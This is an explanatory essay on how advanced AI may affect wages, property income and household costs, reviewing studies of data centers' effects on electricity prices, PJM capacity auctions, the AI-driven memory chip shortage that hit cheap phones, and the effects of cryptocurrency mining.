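People in supplementary jobs would earn less than the cost of replacing them, because otherwise employers would switch to AI. If replacing a nurse for an hour took three hours on a B200 chip, she could earn up to $28.56 an hour at the late November rental price of $9.52 an hour. If the chip rented for 10 cents an hour, she could earn up to 30 cents an hour.

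Other models give similar results. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a worker with exactly the AI's abilities is worth the cost of one machine. People who are good at coordinating others do better, because they make whole teams of AI workers more productive. But in the example plotted in the paper, even their wages fall as AI improves.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) looks at physical work, which may take far more compute to automate than mental work. If there is never enough compute to automate it, people could keep doing essential physical jobs and receive a lasting share of a growing economy. They would keep that share forever only if compute stopped growing or machines could never do the work.

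Restrepo finds that labor's share of national income shrinks toward zero as compute grows and the number of people does not. But a tiny share can still be a good living, and he argues that average wages would be higher after AGI than before it. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would earn the old average wage. A competitive economy already uses workers where they add most to output, so moving them could not raise total output. They must therefore already have been earning at least the old average. The argument covers only the average, so some workers could still lose badly.

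It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. The people in the zone would have to buy land to farm and fuel for their tractors at prices set by the AGI economy. If energy cost eight times as much, they could not live as they had before. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails in this case, though he expects the damage to be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

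This assumption separates Restrepo's model from Barnett's. If the exponent on land and energy in Barnett's formula is zero, tenfold growth in labor and capital leaves the wage unchanged. Another unit of compute then adds as much to output as the last one did, as in Restrepo's model. If land or energy is scarce, each new unit of compute adds less, so the value of compute falls and wages fall with it. Which model applies depends on how quickly the supply of energy can grow, so an economist could accept both and still be unsure about wages.

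### Are people like horses?

The number of horses in America peaked at about 20 million in 1912 and fell to 4.5 million by 1959, according to a commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*. Today there are about 6.65 million, which the commenter attributes to people's enjoyment of riding. Horses must have been less bad at some jobs than at others, which gave them a comparative advantage in those jobs, yet owners sold many of them for slaughter. Economists noticed this puzzle long before the current arguments about AI, for example in Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012).

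The LessWrong essay answers that the theory of comparative advantage never applied to horses. The theory shows that two parties can both do better by trading than by being left alone. Horses could not choose to be left alone, and they did not own themselves. An owner who can take everything a worker produces, or take the worker's land, does not need to offer a bargain that benefits both.

That difference helps people as long as the law protects them, but it does not guarantee them a living. Someone who refuses every low offer needs to own enough to live on, and a city worker has no farm to go back to.

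Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics blogger, thinks the comparison with horses fails for other reasons. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), he argues that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is not a perfect substitute for people. Economists call two kinds of worker perfect substitutes only if one replaces the other at the same rate in every job, so an AI that can replace 1,000 software engineers but only two economists is not a perfect substitute. Even workers with and without college degrees are far from perfect substitutes. When replacement rates differ between jobs, adding AI workers lets people specialize and produce more. Barnett's model excludes this benefit by treating AI as extra human labor.

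Tabarrok adds that people can use new inventions, whereas a horse cannot drive a tractor. People also own the AI, and they will spend some of the profits on things other people make. He concedes that this is not a proof, because the goods people produce could become so cheap that people earn less even while making more. He worries most about fairly expensive robots with humanlike intelligence, which could replace many workers without making society much richer.

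These are good reasons to doubt that wages will collapse simply because AI is capable, but they are less reassuring if energy is scarce. A worker who produces and earns twice as much can still go cold if heating costs eight times as much. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* makes a similar point about land and food, which people must buy whatever their work is worth. In this respect, people could fare worse than horses did, because horses' food was getting cheaper while they were replaced.

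Demand for human company and skill might outlast demand for other work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* calls some goods, such as a concert by human musicians, "human-intrinsic" because part of what customers want is for a person to provide them. If the economy grew a hundredfold and people spent 1% of their income on such goods, sales would equal today's entire output, and the performers and craftspeople could earn more in total than all workers do now. They would be rich if the energy supply kept up with the economy, but if it stayed fixed and the price of energy also rose a hundredfold, as Barnett's formula implies, their earnings would buy far less energy than today's wages do.

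### Income from property

The money that workers lose in these models goes to someone else. Korinek (2021) argued in a presentation that if output rises while wages fall, the owners of whatever is scarce must be making large gains. He expected these to be the owners of land and energy in the long run. Restrepo argues in a footnote that even if land and other resources stayed fixed, total income from wages and those resources would rise, and that people own the resources just as they own their labor.

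That total can rise even as people who own no land or energy earn less. For example, a village of 100 people might produce $100 a day, of which $60 goes to wages, $30 to capital and $10 to the owners of land and energy. If 900 AI workers then arrive and capital grows tenfold, as in the second row of the table, the villagers' wages fall to $48 a day, while income from land and energy rises to $79. The two together rise from $70 to $127. If everyone owns an equal share of the land and energy, each villager gets $1.27 a day instead of 70 cents. A villager who owns none gets 48 cents instead of 60, and pays nearly eight times as much for energy.

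Cheap AI could also raise the price of scarce things less directly. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models people who buy machine-made goods and compete for something in fixed supply, such as land. If software that cost a family $300 a month falls to $100, the family has $200 more to spend on a better location. Its neighbors do too, so the price of land rises. If families instead buy so much more software that they each spend $400, the price of land falls. A low price for AI services therefore doesn't determine whether necessities become more or less expensive.

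After people have bought their machine-made goods, the share of the scarce good that each person gets in Song's model is

access share = (1 − δ) × share of other purchasing power + δ × share of the scarce asset owned

Here δ is the fraction of people's remaining spending that goes to the scarce good. A person with average purchasing power and no property gets 90% of an average share if δ is 0.1, and half if δ is 0.5. Property therefore matters more as land and energy take up more of what people spend. Song shows that spreading land equally can increase inequality if the people who lose land had little other income. The model probably overstates how well people without property would do, because its machines use none of the scarce good.

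A household that owns some energy can withstand a higher price. If it needs n units, owns e of them and has b dollars to spend, it has to buy only the rest, which gives

highest affordable price = b ÷ (n − e)

The poorer household in the earlier example needed half a unit a day, had $2 and couldn't afford enough once the price rose above $4 a unit. If it owned 0.4 units, it could afford the rest at prices up to $20. If it owned the full half unit, it could meet its need at any price.

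This takes little land. At the yields given earlier, about 625 square meters of wheat would supply one person's calories, and a solar plant covering about 810 square meters would produce as much energy as an average American uses for all purposes. Together they would fit on a square plot 38 meters on a side. The owner would also need panels, batteries and fertilizer, but could instead rent the land to someone who had a better use for it. The rent would tend to rise with the prices of food and energy.

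Shares work in a similar way if their dividends rise as fast as energy prices. Dividends that cover a household's energy spending now would then keep covering the same amount of energy, however high the price goes. The household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month spends about $1,960 a year on electricity. If shares pay 3% a year, it would need about $65,000 of them. To cover $5,000 a year of electricity, fuel and the energy that goes into food and goods, it would need about $167,000. Few investments follow energy prices that closely. If only a fifth of a fund's dividends rose with energy prices and the rest stayed flat, the household would need five times as much invested.

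A pension fixed in dollars gives no protection against rising prices, while one that rises with average consumer prices protects people who divide their spending as the average consumer does. Suppose energy is 7% of the average budget and its price rises eightfold while other prices stay the same. The pension goes up by 49%, but a poor pensioner who spends 20% of her income on energy would need a 140% increase to keep buying the same things.

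People would also need to buy shares or land before their wages fall, because afterward they will have little money to do so. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), expect the wealth gap to keep widening. They explain that today, wealthy people who accumulate hammers eventually run short of workers to use them, which makes hammers less valuable and workers more valuable. Once robots can do the work, this limit disappears, and the families that save most and invest best can keep getting richer relative to everyone else indefinitely.

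Many people own nothing that would rise in value with energy. In 2022 about 42% of American families held no shares, even through a retirement account, and about a third did not own their home, according to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances. Owning a home protects a family from rising rents, but an apartment owner has no land and often no roof for solar panels. In poorer countries fewer people own shares, though many families farm their own land. In both rich and poor countries, a tenant in a large city usually has only wages and support from the government or relatives.

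## Have data centers raised household electricity prices?

American households and data centers already buy power from the same grids, so economists can check whether data centers have made households pay more. Many people already think they have. In Heatmap Pro polling, the share of people who blamed data centers for higher electricity prices rose from 28% in the summer of 2025 to 53% a year later, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Rising Electricity Rates*.

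Household electricity prices have risen 33% since 2019, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. Until 2024, electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation. In 2025, household prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review supported by Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

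Many of the causes of rising household electricity prices have nothing to do with computing. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that wildfire costs add about 4 cents to each kilowatt-hour in California, and that repairs after the winter storms of 2024 cost a typical Central Maine Power household about $20 a month. Utilities are also replacing old poles and transformers nationwide. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that prices rose faster than inflation in 27 states between 2019 and 2025 and more slowly in the other 23.

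Researchers at the laboratory also found that growth in electricity use was associated with lower retail prices between 2019 and 2024, according to the think tank AEI. Companies prefer to build where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap, so low prices could have attracted the data centers, and the finding doesn't show that data centers make power cheaper. To find out what data centers did to prices, economists need to estimate what prices would have been without them.

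### Studies of what customers pay

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) uses the 1947 plan for the interstate highways as an instrument, meaning something that should affect electricity prices only by influencing where data centers are built. Fiber-optic cables, which data centers need, usually run beside highways, so states with more planned highway later attracted more data centers. Because large, rich states have more highway and more of everything else, the study adjusts for population and economic output. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, the power industry's research institute.

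They found that data centers had lowered household prices. Across the 48 mainland states from 2015 to 2024, they report that doubling a state's data center capacity cut the price by 3.5% (95% confidence interval 1.4% to 12.1%). Their equation relates logarithms, so the cut from an exact doubling is 2.4% (2^−0.035 ≈ 0.976). For 2019 to 2024, the effect was half as large. When they looked only at changes from one year to the next, the effect was zero, which they take as a sign that the savings arrive slowly.

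They attribute the result to fixed costs being spread over more customers. But the highway plan never changes, so they could not use it to compare a state with its own past and instead compared each state with others in its region. If states with many highways have cheap power for some other reason, such as flat land or an industrial past, this method would wrongly credit data centers. When they compared each state with itself, without the highway plan, the effect was about a tenth as large. They also warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could reverse the result.

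Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Who Pays for Growth?*, a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They tracked utilities' prices and investments after data centers arrived between 2010 and 2024. Household prices rose 2.1%, and the average price across all customers rose 2.7%. That average rose 5.6% at investor-owned utilities but did not rise at cooperatives, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).

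Investor-owned utilities have a motive to build, because regulators let them earn a profit on the value of their equipment. Meeks and colleagues found that this value grew after data centers arrived. Prices rose less where the utility also made fuller use of its equipment.

Yue and Zeng, at Georgia Tech, compared counties that got a data center with counties that did not. A utility usually charges the same rates across many counties, which makes any local effect harder to detect, so the clearest results come from counties that share their utility with few others. In those counties, household prices rose 3.6% and industrial prices rose 6.6%.

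Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, studied 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that serve them. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports their estimate that data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour (0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour), about 4% of the total household increase over the period. They estimated that industrial prices rose by $5.40 per megawatt-hour because of the data centers, about 15% of the total industrial increase.

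The increases came from data centers that rent space to other companies. The three researchers found no clear effect from the largest technology companies' own data centers. They received no research funding from the companies they discuss, though Netessine held a part-time research post at Amazon until April 2026.

### Wholesale prices

Utilities that don't generate enough power buy the rest at a wholesale price that changes hourly. In *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimated how data centers affected that price. They listed the running costs of more than 3,000 generators that burn coal, gas or oil. For each hour, their model switches on the cheapest generators first until supply meets demand, and the last one switched on sets the price. They then removed the data centers' demand and ran the model again.

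By 2025, data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally and by 15.0% in northern Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster. In the preferred scenario, the national figure reaches 12.3% by 2028. These estimates come from an October 2026 revision that lets 23 regional markets trade with each other. The March version, which held trade between regions fixed, estimated the past effect at 2% to 6% and the effect by 2028 at about 20% with moderate growth. The estimates evidently depend a good deal on modeling choices.

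A 6.9% increase in the wholesale price does not mean a 6.9% increase in bills. Kay and colleagues note that energy makes up about half of the retail price, with wires and other costs making up the rest. If utilities pass the whole increase on and nothing else changes, then

retail increase ≈ ½ × wholesale increase

This gives about 3.5% nationally by 2025, 7.5% in northern Virginia and 6% nationally by 2028. The table applies these estimates to the household from earlier, which uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month and pays $163.

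| Estimate | Change in household price | Change in monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues, each doubling of a state's data center capacity | −3.5% | −$5.70 |
| Rana, Kaps and Netessine, 42 utilities | +0.17¢ per kWh | +$1.50 |
| Meeks and colleagues, after data centers arrive | +2.1% | +$3.40 |
| Kay and colleagues, national, if fully passed on | +3.45% | +$5.60 |
| Yue and Zeng, counties with few neighbors on the same utility | +3.6% | +$5.90 |
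| Kay and colleagues, northern Virginia, if fully passed on | +7.5% | +$12.20 |

### Why the answers differ

Data centers use over a fifth of Virginia's electricity, yet Watten and colleagues found that the state's electricity rates rose about as much as the national average between 2019 and 2024. This finding and the result in the last row can both be true, because data centers also pay part of the cost of the wires, which the Dallas model leaves out.

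The period studied also matters. Most of the data in the retail price studies come from years when many grids had spare capacity, and two of the studies end in 2024. PJM's higher capacity prices, described below, didn't reach customers until June 2025.

Any study that compares places with and without data centers will miss price increases that both share. If a data center in Virginia raised the price of power by 1 cent per kilowatt-hour throughout the mid-Atlantic, a comparison of Virginia with New Jersey would find no effect, even though customers in both states were paying more. Watten and colleagues looked for effects on neighboring states and found nothing clear, but the highway plan predicted data centers so poorly in that test that it could hardly have detected an effect. They also left out any effect on the national price of natural gas, which they expect was small because power for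 data centers accounted for only about 2% of American gas use in 2024.

Averages can also hide local price increases. When the power lines into a city are full, cheap electricity from elsewhere can't reach it, and prices there rise. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) reports that Cheng Feng and Fengqi You, at Cornell University, estimated that data centers raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth and by almost 20% in the southern Bay Area. For Texas as a whole, the March version of the Dallas model found that data centers had added less than $1 per megawatt-hour. Kay and colleagues attribute this small increase to the state's rapid construction of new supply.

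*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models Texas in 2030 and shows how much the location of data centers can matter. It first places 5 GW of data centers at different points on today's grid. With the data centers near Houston, 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand go unmet over a summer season. The shortfall is more than 500 times as large when they are at Childress, a small town in north Texas, because the lines cannot deliver the power.

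They then added all 371 data centers that companies had announced, totaling 38.9 GW, along with the cheapest mix of new lines and power plants to serve them. Modeled household prices rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour with the weather of 2023, and by 1.28 to 2.26 cents across five years of weather. The 1.64-cent increase would add about $15 to the monthly bill of a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours. Roughly two-thirds of that increase came from higher wholesale prices and the rest from charges for new lines. When the model allowed gas plants beside the data centers, the increase fell to 0.92 cents. The projection assumes that companies build everything they have announced, so it is better evidence of the value of well-placed supply than of what Texans will pay.

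### How regulators divide the cost

When a utility builds something, state regulators decide how much it may collect from customers. The basic rule is

allowed revenue = value of equipment × allowed return + operating costs

If a utility builds a $100 million substation and regulators allow a return of 7.5%, it can collect $7.5 million a year on top of its operating costs, which include wear on the equipment. Regulators divide this $7.5 million among groups of customers, often by their share of demand at the busiest hours. If households account for 40% of that demand, they pay $3 million a year, even if the utility built the substation for a data center.

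Feng and You estimated that data center growth caused $8.25 billion in costs on four large American grids in 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, the data centers paid 38% of that and residents paid most of the rest.

In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies and, by contrast, found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. They work for the consulting firm E3, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for their report and reviewed it before publication. An earlier E3 study of Amazon's data centers found that each site paid its utility an average of $3.4 million more than it cost to serve.

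The disagreement may be partly about which costs to count. A utility can compare what one data center pays with the cost of serving it, but a large power line benefits many users across a region, and someone has to decide how much of the line the data center made necessary. Who funded the research is another reason for caution, although E3 also found no past cost shift in a study for Virginia's legislature.

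Contracts can also hide a subsidy. Ari Peskoe and Eliza Martin of Harvard Law School argued in March 2025 that utilities compete for data centers by offering them special contracts, typically at less than the utility's cost, and can recover the difference from other customers. S&P Global (2025) reported that some of these contracts are secret. Outsiders can't easily check whether a secret price covers the utility's cost.

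### PJM's capacity auctions

PJM's region is the clearest case of demand growing faster than supply. PJM pays power plants for the electricity they produce. It also holds auctions that pay them to be available in a future year, which is meant to keep enough plants ready for the hottest and coldest days. PJM also pays some customers for promising to cut their use on those days.

Each plant owner names the lowest payment it would accept. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough capacity, and the most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for all of them. The price is in dollars per megawatt-day, the payment for keeping one megawatt available for one day.

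In a small hypothetical grid, plants offer 90 MW at $30 per MW per day, 10 MW at $50 and 10 MW at $270. Customers need 98 MW, so the $50 offer sets the price for all of it, and they pay $4,900 a day. A new data center then adds 4 MW of demand, bringing the total to 102 MW. The grid has to accept 2 MW of the $270 capacity, which raises the price for everyone to $270. The original customers now pay $26,460 a day. Only $540 of the grid's total daily spending goes to the most expensive plant.

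In PJM's actual auction, the price for most of its region rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time* gives the three later results. The last column of the table below shows what the household with the $163 bill would pay, assuming it draws 2.5 kilowatts when the grid is busiest, about twice its average.

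| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | Cost to the household per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.20 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $20.50 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $25.00 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $25.40 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $24.70 |

The price would have gone higher without a cap. PJM agreed with the governors of all 13 states in its region and the federal energy regulator on a maximum and minimum price for four auctions, according to the American Public Power Association. The last three auctions all ended at the maximum. Even at that price, PJM could not buy enough capacity to meet its reliability target. In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced that it had bought 138,318 MW for the year beginning in June 2028, which was 6,831 MW too little. The previous auction had fallen short by 6.5 GW, PJM's first shortfall ever, according to Utility Dive.

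### How much of the increase came from data centers?

Beer and colleagues estimated that growth in demand, mostly from data centers, caused about half of the jump from $28.92 to $269.92. They attributed the other half to power plant closures, changes in the auction's rules and other factors. PJM's independent market monitor, a company that checks the market for abuse, estimated a larger effect from data centers. It recalculated the auction for the year beginning in June 2025 without data centers and found that they accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total, or 63%.

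These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because there is no single correct way to divide a price increase among its causes. Suppose the small grid had lost a cheap 5 MW plant just before the data center arrived. The grid would not have had to accept any $270 offers if either the plant had stayed open or the data center had not come, so the entire price jump can be attributed to either event.

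For the household in the table, half of the first jump is about $9 a month, and the market monitor's share is about $13. Both are larger than most of the national estimates, as expected in a region short of supply.

The effect on a customer's bill depends on how the local utility gets its power. POWER Magazine notes that customers don't pay the auction price on all of the capacity, since some utilities supply themselves or have signed separate contracts. A utility that owns its plants collects the high price as well as paying it, and regulators can return the gain to customers. Most of New Jersey's utilities have to buy all their capacity, so they have no such gain to offset the price.

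*Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Tuvel, 2026) answers its title question "mostly not yet" after a year of study. But New Jersey households pay the same capacity price as households in Virginia and Ohio, so a data center in either of those states can raise that price.

### Who receives the money?

High prices have so far attracted very few new power plants, although they are supposed to encourage construction. New and upgraded plants supplied only 524.7 MW in the latest auction, according to POWER Magazine, down from 774 MW in the one before. They will receive about $62 million, or 0.4%, of the auction's $16.4 billion. The rest will go to existing plants and to customers who promise to cut their use.

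Some of that money covers staff and repairs at old plants, and some of those plants would close if the price were low, which would make the shortage worse. But a plant whose owner accepted $28.92 one year received more than nine times as much the next, without producing anything extra.

Kay and colleagues found something similar in the market for electricity itself. About half of the extra money buyers paid because of data centers went to plants that would have run anyway and whose costs had not changed. Where a regulated utility owns the plants, its customers should eventually get that money back. Elsewhere it goes to the plants' shareholders, so households without shares pay the higher price and get none of the money back.

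The response has been weak mainly because new supply takes years to build. PJM held its latest auction 23 months before the year it covered, while the wait for a large gas turbine is around six years. Projects that don't need turbines have also been slow. In July 2025, PJM (2025) counted more than 46,000 MW of projects that it had approved but developers had not yet built, and blamed permits, supply chains and changing costs. Meanwhile, its forecast of peak demand rose again between the last two auctions, by about 2,000 MW, mainly because of data centers.

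The cap protects households from higher prices, but it may discourage construction. At $325 per megawatt-day, a plant earns about $119 per kilowatt a year in capacity payments. At the earlier cost of $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt, an investor in a new gas plant needs about $235 to $352 per kilowatt a year to earn a 10% return over 20 years. Capacity payments cover a third to a half of that, and the plant has to earn the rest by selling electricity. A higher price could make more projects worthwhile, but while turbine factories are fully booked, most of the extra money would go to existing plants.

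### Are households being priced out?

Data centers have so far had little effect on the average American family's budget. Electricity makes up 1.27% of consumer spending, according to Kay and colleagues, so a 3.45% increase in its price costs a family about 44 cents for every $1,000 it spends.

Poor families spend a much larger share of their income on electricity. If the household with the $163 bill earns $1,500 a month, it already spends 11% of its income on electricity. The $9 to $13 a month that data centers may have added in PJM would take another 0.6% to 0.9%. The full increase in capacity prices since 2024, whatever its cause, would take 1.5%. A family with nothing left at the end of the month may have to skip another bill to pay that. The burden falls disproportionately on rural and lower-income households, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest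 on lower income*, a report on the Cornell study.

Still, AI buyers are far from taking the power that families need. Suppose the same household could cut its use to 500 kilowatt-hours a month and spend at most $300 a month on electricity. By the rule given earlier, it could meet its needs until the price passed $300 ÷ 500, or 60 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times today's average. The market monitor's estimate implies that data centers added about 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in PJM. They would have to add roughly 30 times as much to push this household past its limit.

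Some families already can't afford their energy bills. The National Energy Assistance Directors Association, which represents the officials who run state programs that help with those bills, estimated that utilities disconnected about 3.5 million households in 2024 and expected as many as 4 million disconnections in 2025. Prices were rising for many reasons, and the price studies don't show how many of these households would have kept their service without data centers. If Rana, Kaps and Netessine are right, data centers caused about 4% of the price increase at the utilities they studied. The share in PJM since 2025 is probably much larger.

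## When has computing outbid other buyers for chips or power?

By most estimates, data centers have changed household electricity prices by only a few percent. Computing has harmed other customers much more in two cases. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies bought so much computer memory that phone and laptop makers ran short of it. A few years earlier, cryptocurrency miners, who run computers to earn digital coins, moved into towns with cheap electricity and pushed up residents' bills.

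### How memory factories choose what to make

Phones, laptops and AI servers all use two kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data a computer is working on, and NAND flash memory keeps files when the power is off. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together earn about 87% of the world's DRAM revenue, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026).

AI chips need a special form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking thin layers of memory on top of each other. HBM starts out on the same silicon wafers as the memory in a phone. By a common industry estimate, a gigabit of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM. Leaving aside the cost of stacking, a factory therefore earns more from HBM only if

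HBM price per gigabit > 3 × ordinary DRAM price per gigabit

DRAM used to sell for 20 to 30 cents a gigabit, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. When ordinary memory sold for 25 cents, HBM had to sell for more than 75 cents. As factories moved toward HBM, ordinary memory became scarcer and more expensive. By the third quarter of 2026, the average price of all DRAM was $1.90. If ordinary memory sold for that much, HBM would have to sell for more than $5.70. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects the newest HBM to sell for $3 to $5.50 in 2027.

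At those prices, manufacturers have good reason to make ordinary memory again, but phone makers have gained little because AI companies now want it too. AI agents rely heavily on general-purpose processors, which use the same kind of DRAM as a PC. AI data centers used to have one such processor for every four AI chips and now have one for every two, according to 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). In the year to the third quarter of 2026, HBM revenue nearly doubled, while revenue from the DRAM used in PCs and ordinary servers grew sixfold.

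Sam Altman complained on a podcast about how much scarce DRAM people keep in their PCs, calling it "quite terrible," according to TechRadar. After a backlash, he said people had taken his remarks out of context.

### How far prices rose, and how little supply did

A standard 16-gigabit DRAM chip cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, five and a half times as much. The supply of flash memory responded only weakly to higher prices. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports that flash revenue rose around 400% in a year while manufacturers shipped only 14% more flash. The price per bit must have risen by about 340%, which implies a supply elasticity of about 0.04 over one year, compared with about 0.4 over two years for GE Vernova's gas turbines. Even 0.04 may be too high, since manufacturers usually ship more memory each year regardless of price.

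New factories take years because they need dust-free halls and hundreds of specialized machines, some of which only one or two companies make. Engineers then spend months reducing the number of defective chips. Manufacturers also remember the 2022–2023 collapse in memory prices, which hurt companies that had expanded. 凤凰网科技 reports that Counterpoint expects the main new factories to start production only in 2028.

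The largest cloud companies kept buying despite the higher prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that their capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory making up 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. For every $100 they invested in 2025, they would spend $93 on memory in 2026 and $202 in 2027. Their spending on everything else would fall from $105 in 2026 to $95 in 2027. It would be odd for them to spend less on AI chips, buildings and power equipment during a construction boom, so the 68% estimate may be too high. If it is right, expensive memory will slow AI companies down, which expensive electricity has not done.

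### Who went without

Micron (2025) announced in December that it would stop selling Crucial, its consumer memory and storage brand, and end shipments in February 2026. The company shifted the output to AI and other business customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron is killing Crucial SSDs and memory in AI pivot*. Kulveit and colleagues worry that suppliers will abandon products that only people buy. This is a small example, although shoppers could still buy other brands.

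Samsung makes both the memory that is in short supply and phones that need it. In the third quarter of 2026 it earned a record operating profit of about $80 billion, while its mobile and network division lost money.

Expensive memory hurts the makers of cheap phones most. A basic phone might have 4 gigabytes (32 gigabits) of DRAM, which would cost $8 at 25 cents a gigabit and $61 at $1.90. Passing on that increase would raise the price of a $150 phone by 35%. The price of a $1,000 phone with three times as much memory would rise by only 16%, and its buyers can more easily afford the increase.

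Phone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, the largest drop on record, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) by IDC, a research firm that tracks device sales. IDC published a new forecast in December, which *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes. The table gives the forecast's main figures, with the third row calculated from the two above it.

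| Devices shipped worldwide | 2025 | 2027 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All smartphones | 1,267 million | 953 million | −25% |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | 180 million | −66% |
| Smartphones at $200 or more | 734 million | 773 million | +5% |
| PCs | 296 million | 227 million | −23% |

The whole decline in phone shipments comes from the cheapest phones. Some of those 353 million missing phones will still be sold, but for more than $200, so people who wanted a cheaper one will have to pay more or do without. IDC expects the average price of a phone to rise by about 50% over the two years, to $682, partly because cheap phones will drop out of the average. Counterpoint forecasts a 6% fall in phone shipments in 2027, compared with IDC's forecast of 12.6%, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026).

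AI buyers outbid phone buyers for memory in roughly the way the argument says they could outbid people for energy. They outbid the poorest customers first, within about a year, while richer customers mostly paid more and kept buying. But families can't put off heating the way they can put off replacing a phone, and IDC reports that many people are keeping their old phones longer. If electricity prices had risen as much as the price of that DRAM chip, American households would pay about $1 per kilowatt-hour, well above the 60 cents at which the poor household described earlier could no longer meet its needs.

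### The shortage in late 2026

Memory prices are still rising, but more slowly. TrendForce expected fourth-quarter contract prices to rise by 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM and 15% to 20% for flash, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027 imply that ordinary DRAM prices will rise by another 8% to 31% over the year, while Counterpoint expects prices to level off around mid-2027.

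Sources disagree about DRAM supply. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry insiders expected the leading manufacturers to supply 30% to 50% less DRAM for two or three quarters. TrendForce expected total DRAM shipments to rise in the fourth quarter. Both could be right if manufacturers are sending more memory to customers with long-term contracts and leaving less for everyone else. Gangwar reports that these contracts and other AI orders already take about half of all memory capacity.

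The contracts also limit price increases on about half of all DRAM purchases. According to 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, these limits have kept the price of some server memory from rising as much as the market average. The limits therefore protect some of the richest buyers, unlike a rule that reserves energy for households.

Phone and PC makers have had some help from smaller Taiwanese manufacturers, which sold more of the older kinds of memory as the three big companies moved to newer ones. Revenue at Nanya, the largest of these smaller firms, rose 60% in one quarter, but its $4.2 billion is only about 2% of the world total. IDC expects real relief in the second half of 2028 and thinks new factories will supply AI and servers first. Relief could come sooner if the unsold servers of late November are the start of a slump.

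The same shortage has affected graphics cards, which draw the images in video games. Manufacturers are phasing out an older type of memory for these cards, and AI chips account for much of the demand for the newer type. An earlier shortage occurred in 2021, when people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum bought so many graphics cards that shops sold out and resellers charged far more than the list price. It ended in 2022, as cryptocurrency prices fell and Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining.

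### Bitcoin mining in upstate New York

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to solve mathematical puzzles, and the winner of each round receives new coins. Their main running cost is electricity, so they look for places where it is cheap. Heatmap's *Crypto Mining Consumes a Mind-Boggling 2% of U.S. Electricity* reports an early government estimate that mining probably used between 0.6% and 2.3% of American electricity.

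Upstate New York attracted cryptocurrency miners early with its hydropower and cold weather, which helps to cool the machines. To find out how mining affected electricity bills, Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023), in *When cryptomining comes to town*, combined monthly records of each town's electricity use with local wholesale prices. They used the price of Bitcoin as an instrument, because a higher price makes miners want more electricity but gives a local shopkeeper no reason to use more or less. Changes in electricity prices that follow the Bitcoin price should therefore come from mining.

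They found that a 10% rise in the Bitcoin price raised wholesale electricity prices by about 1.4%. In their preferred estimate, households cut their use by only 2.7% for each 10% increase in electricity prices, so most paid more instead of going without.

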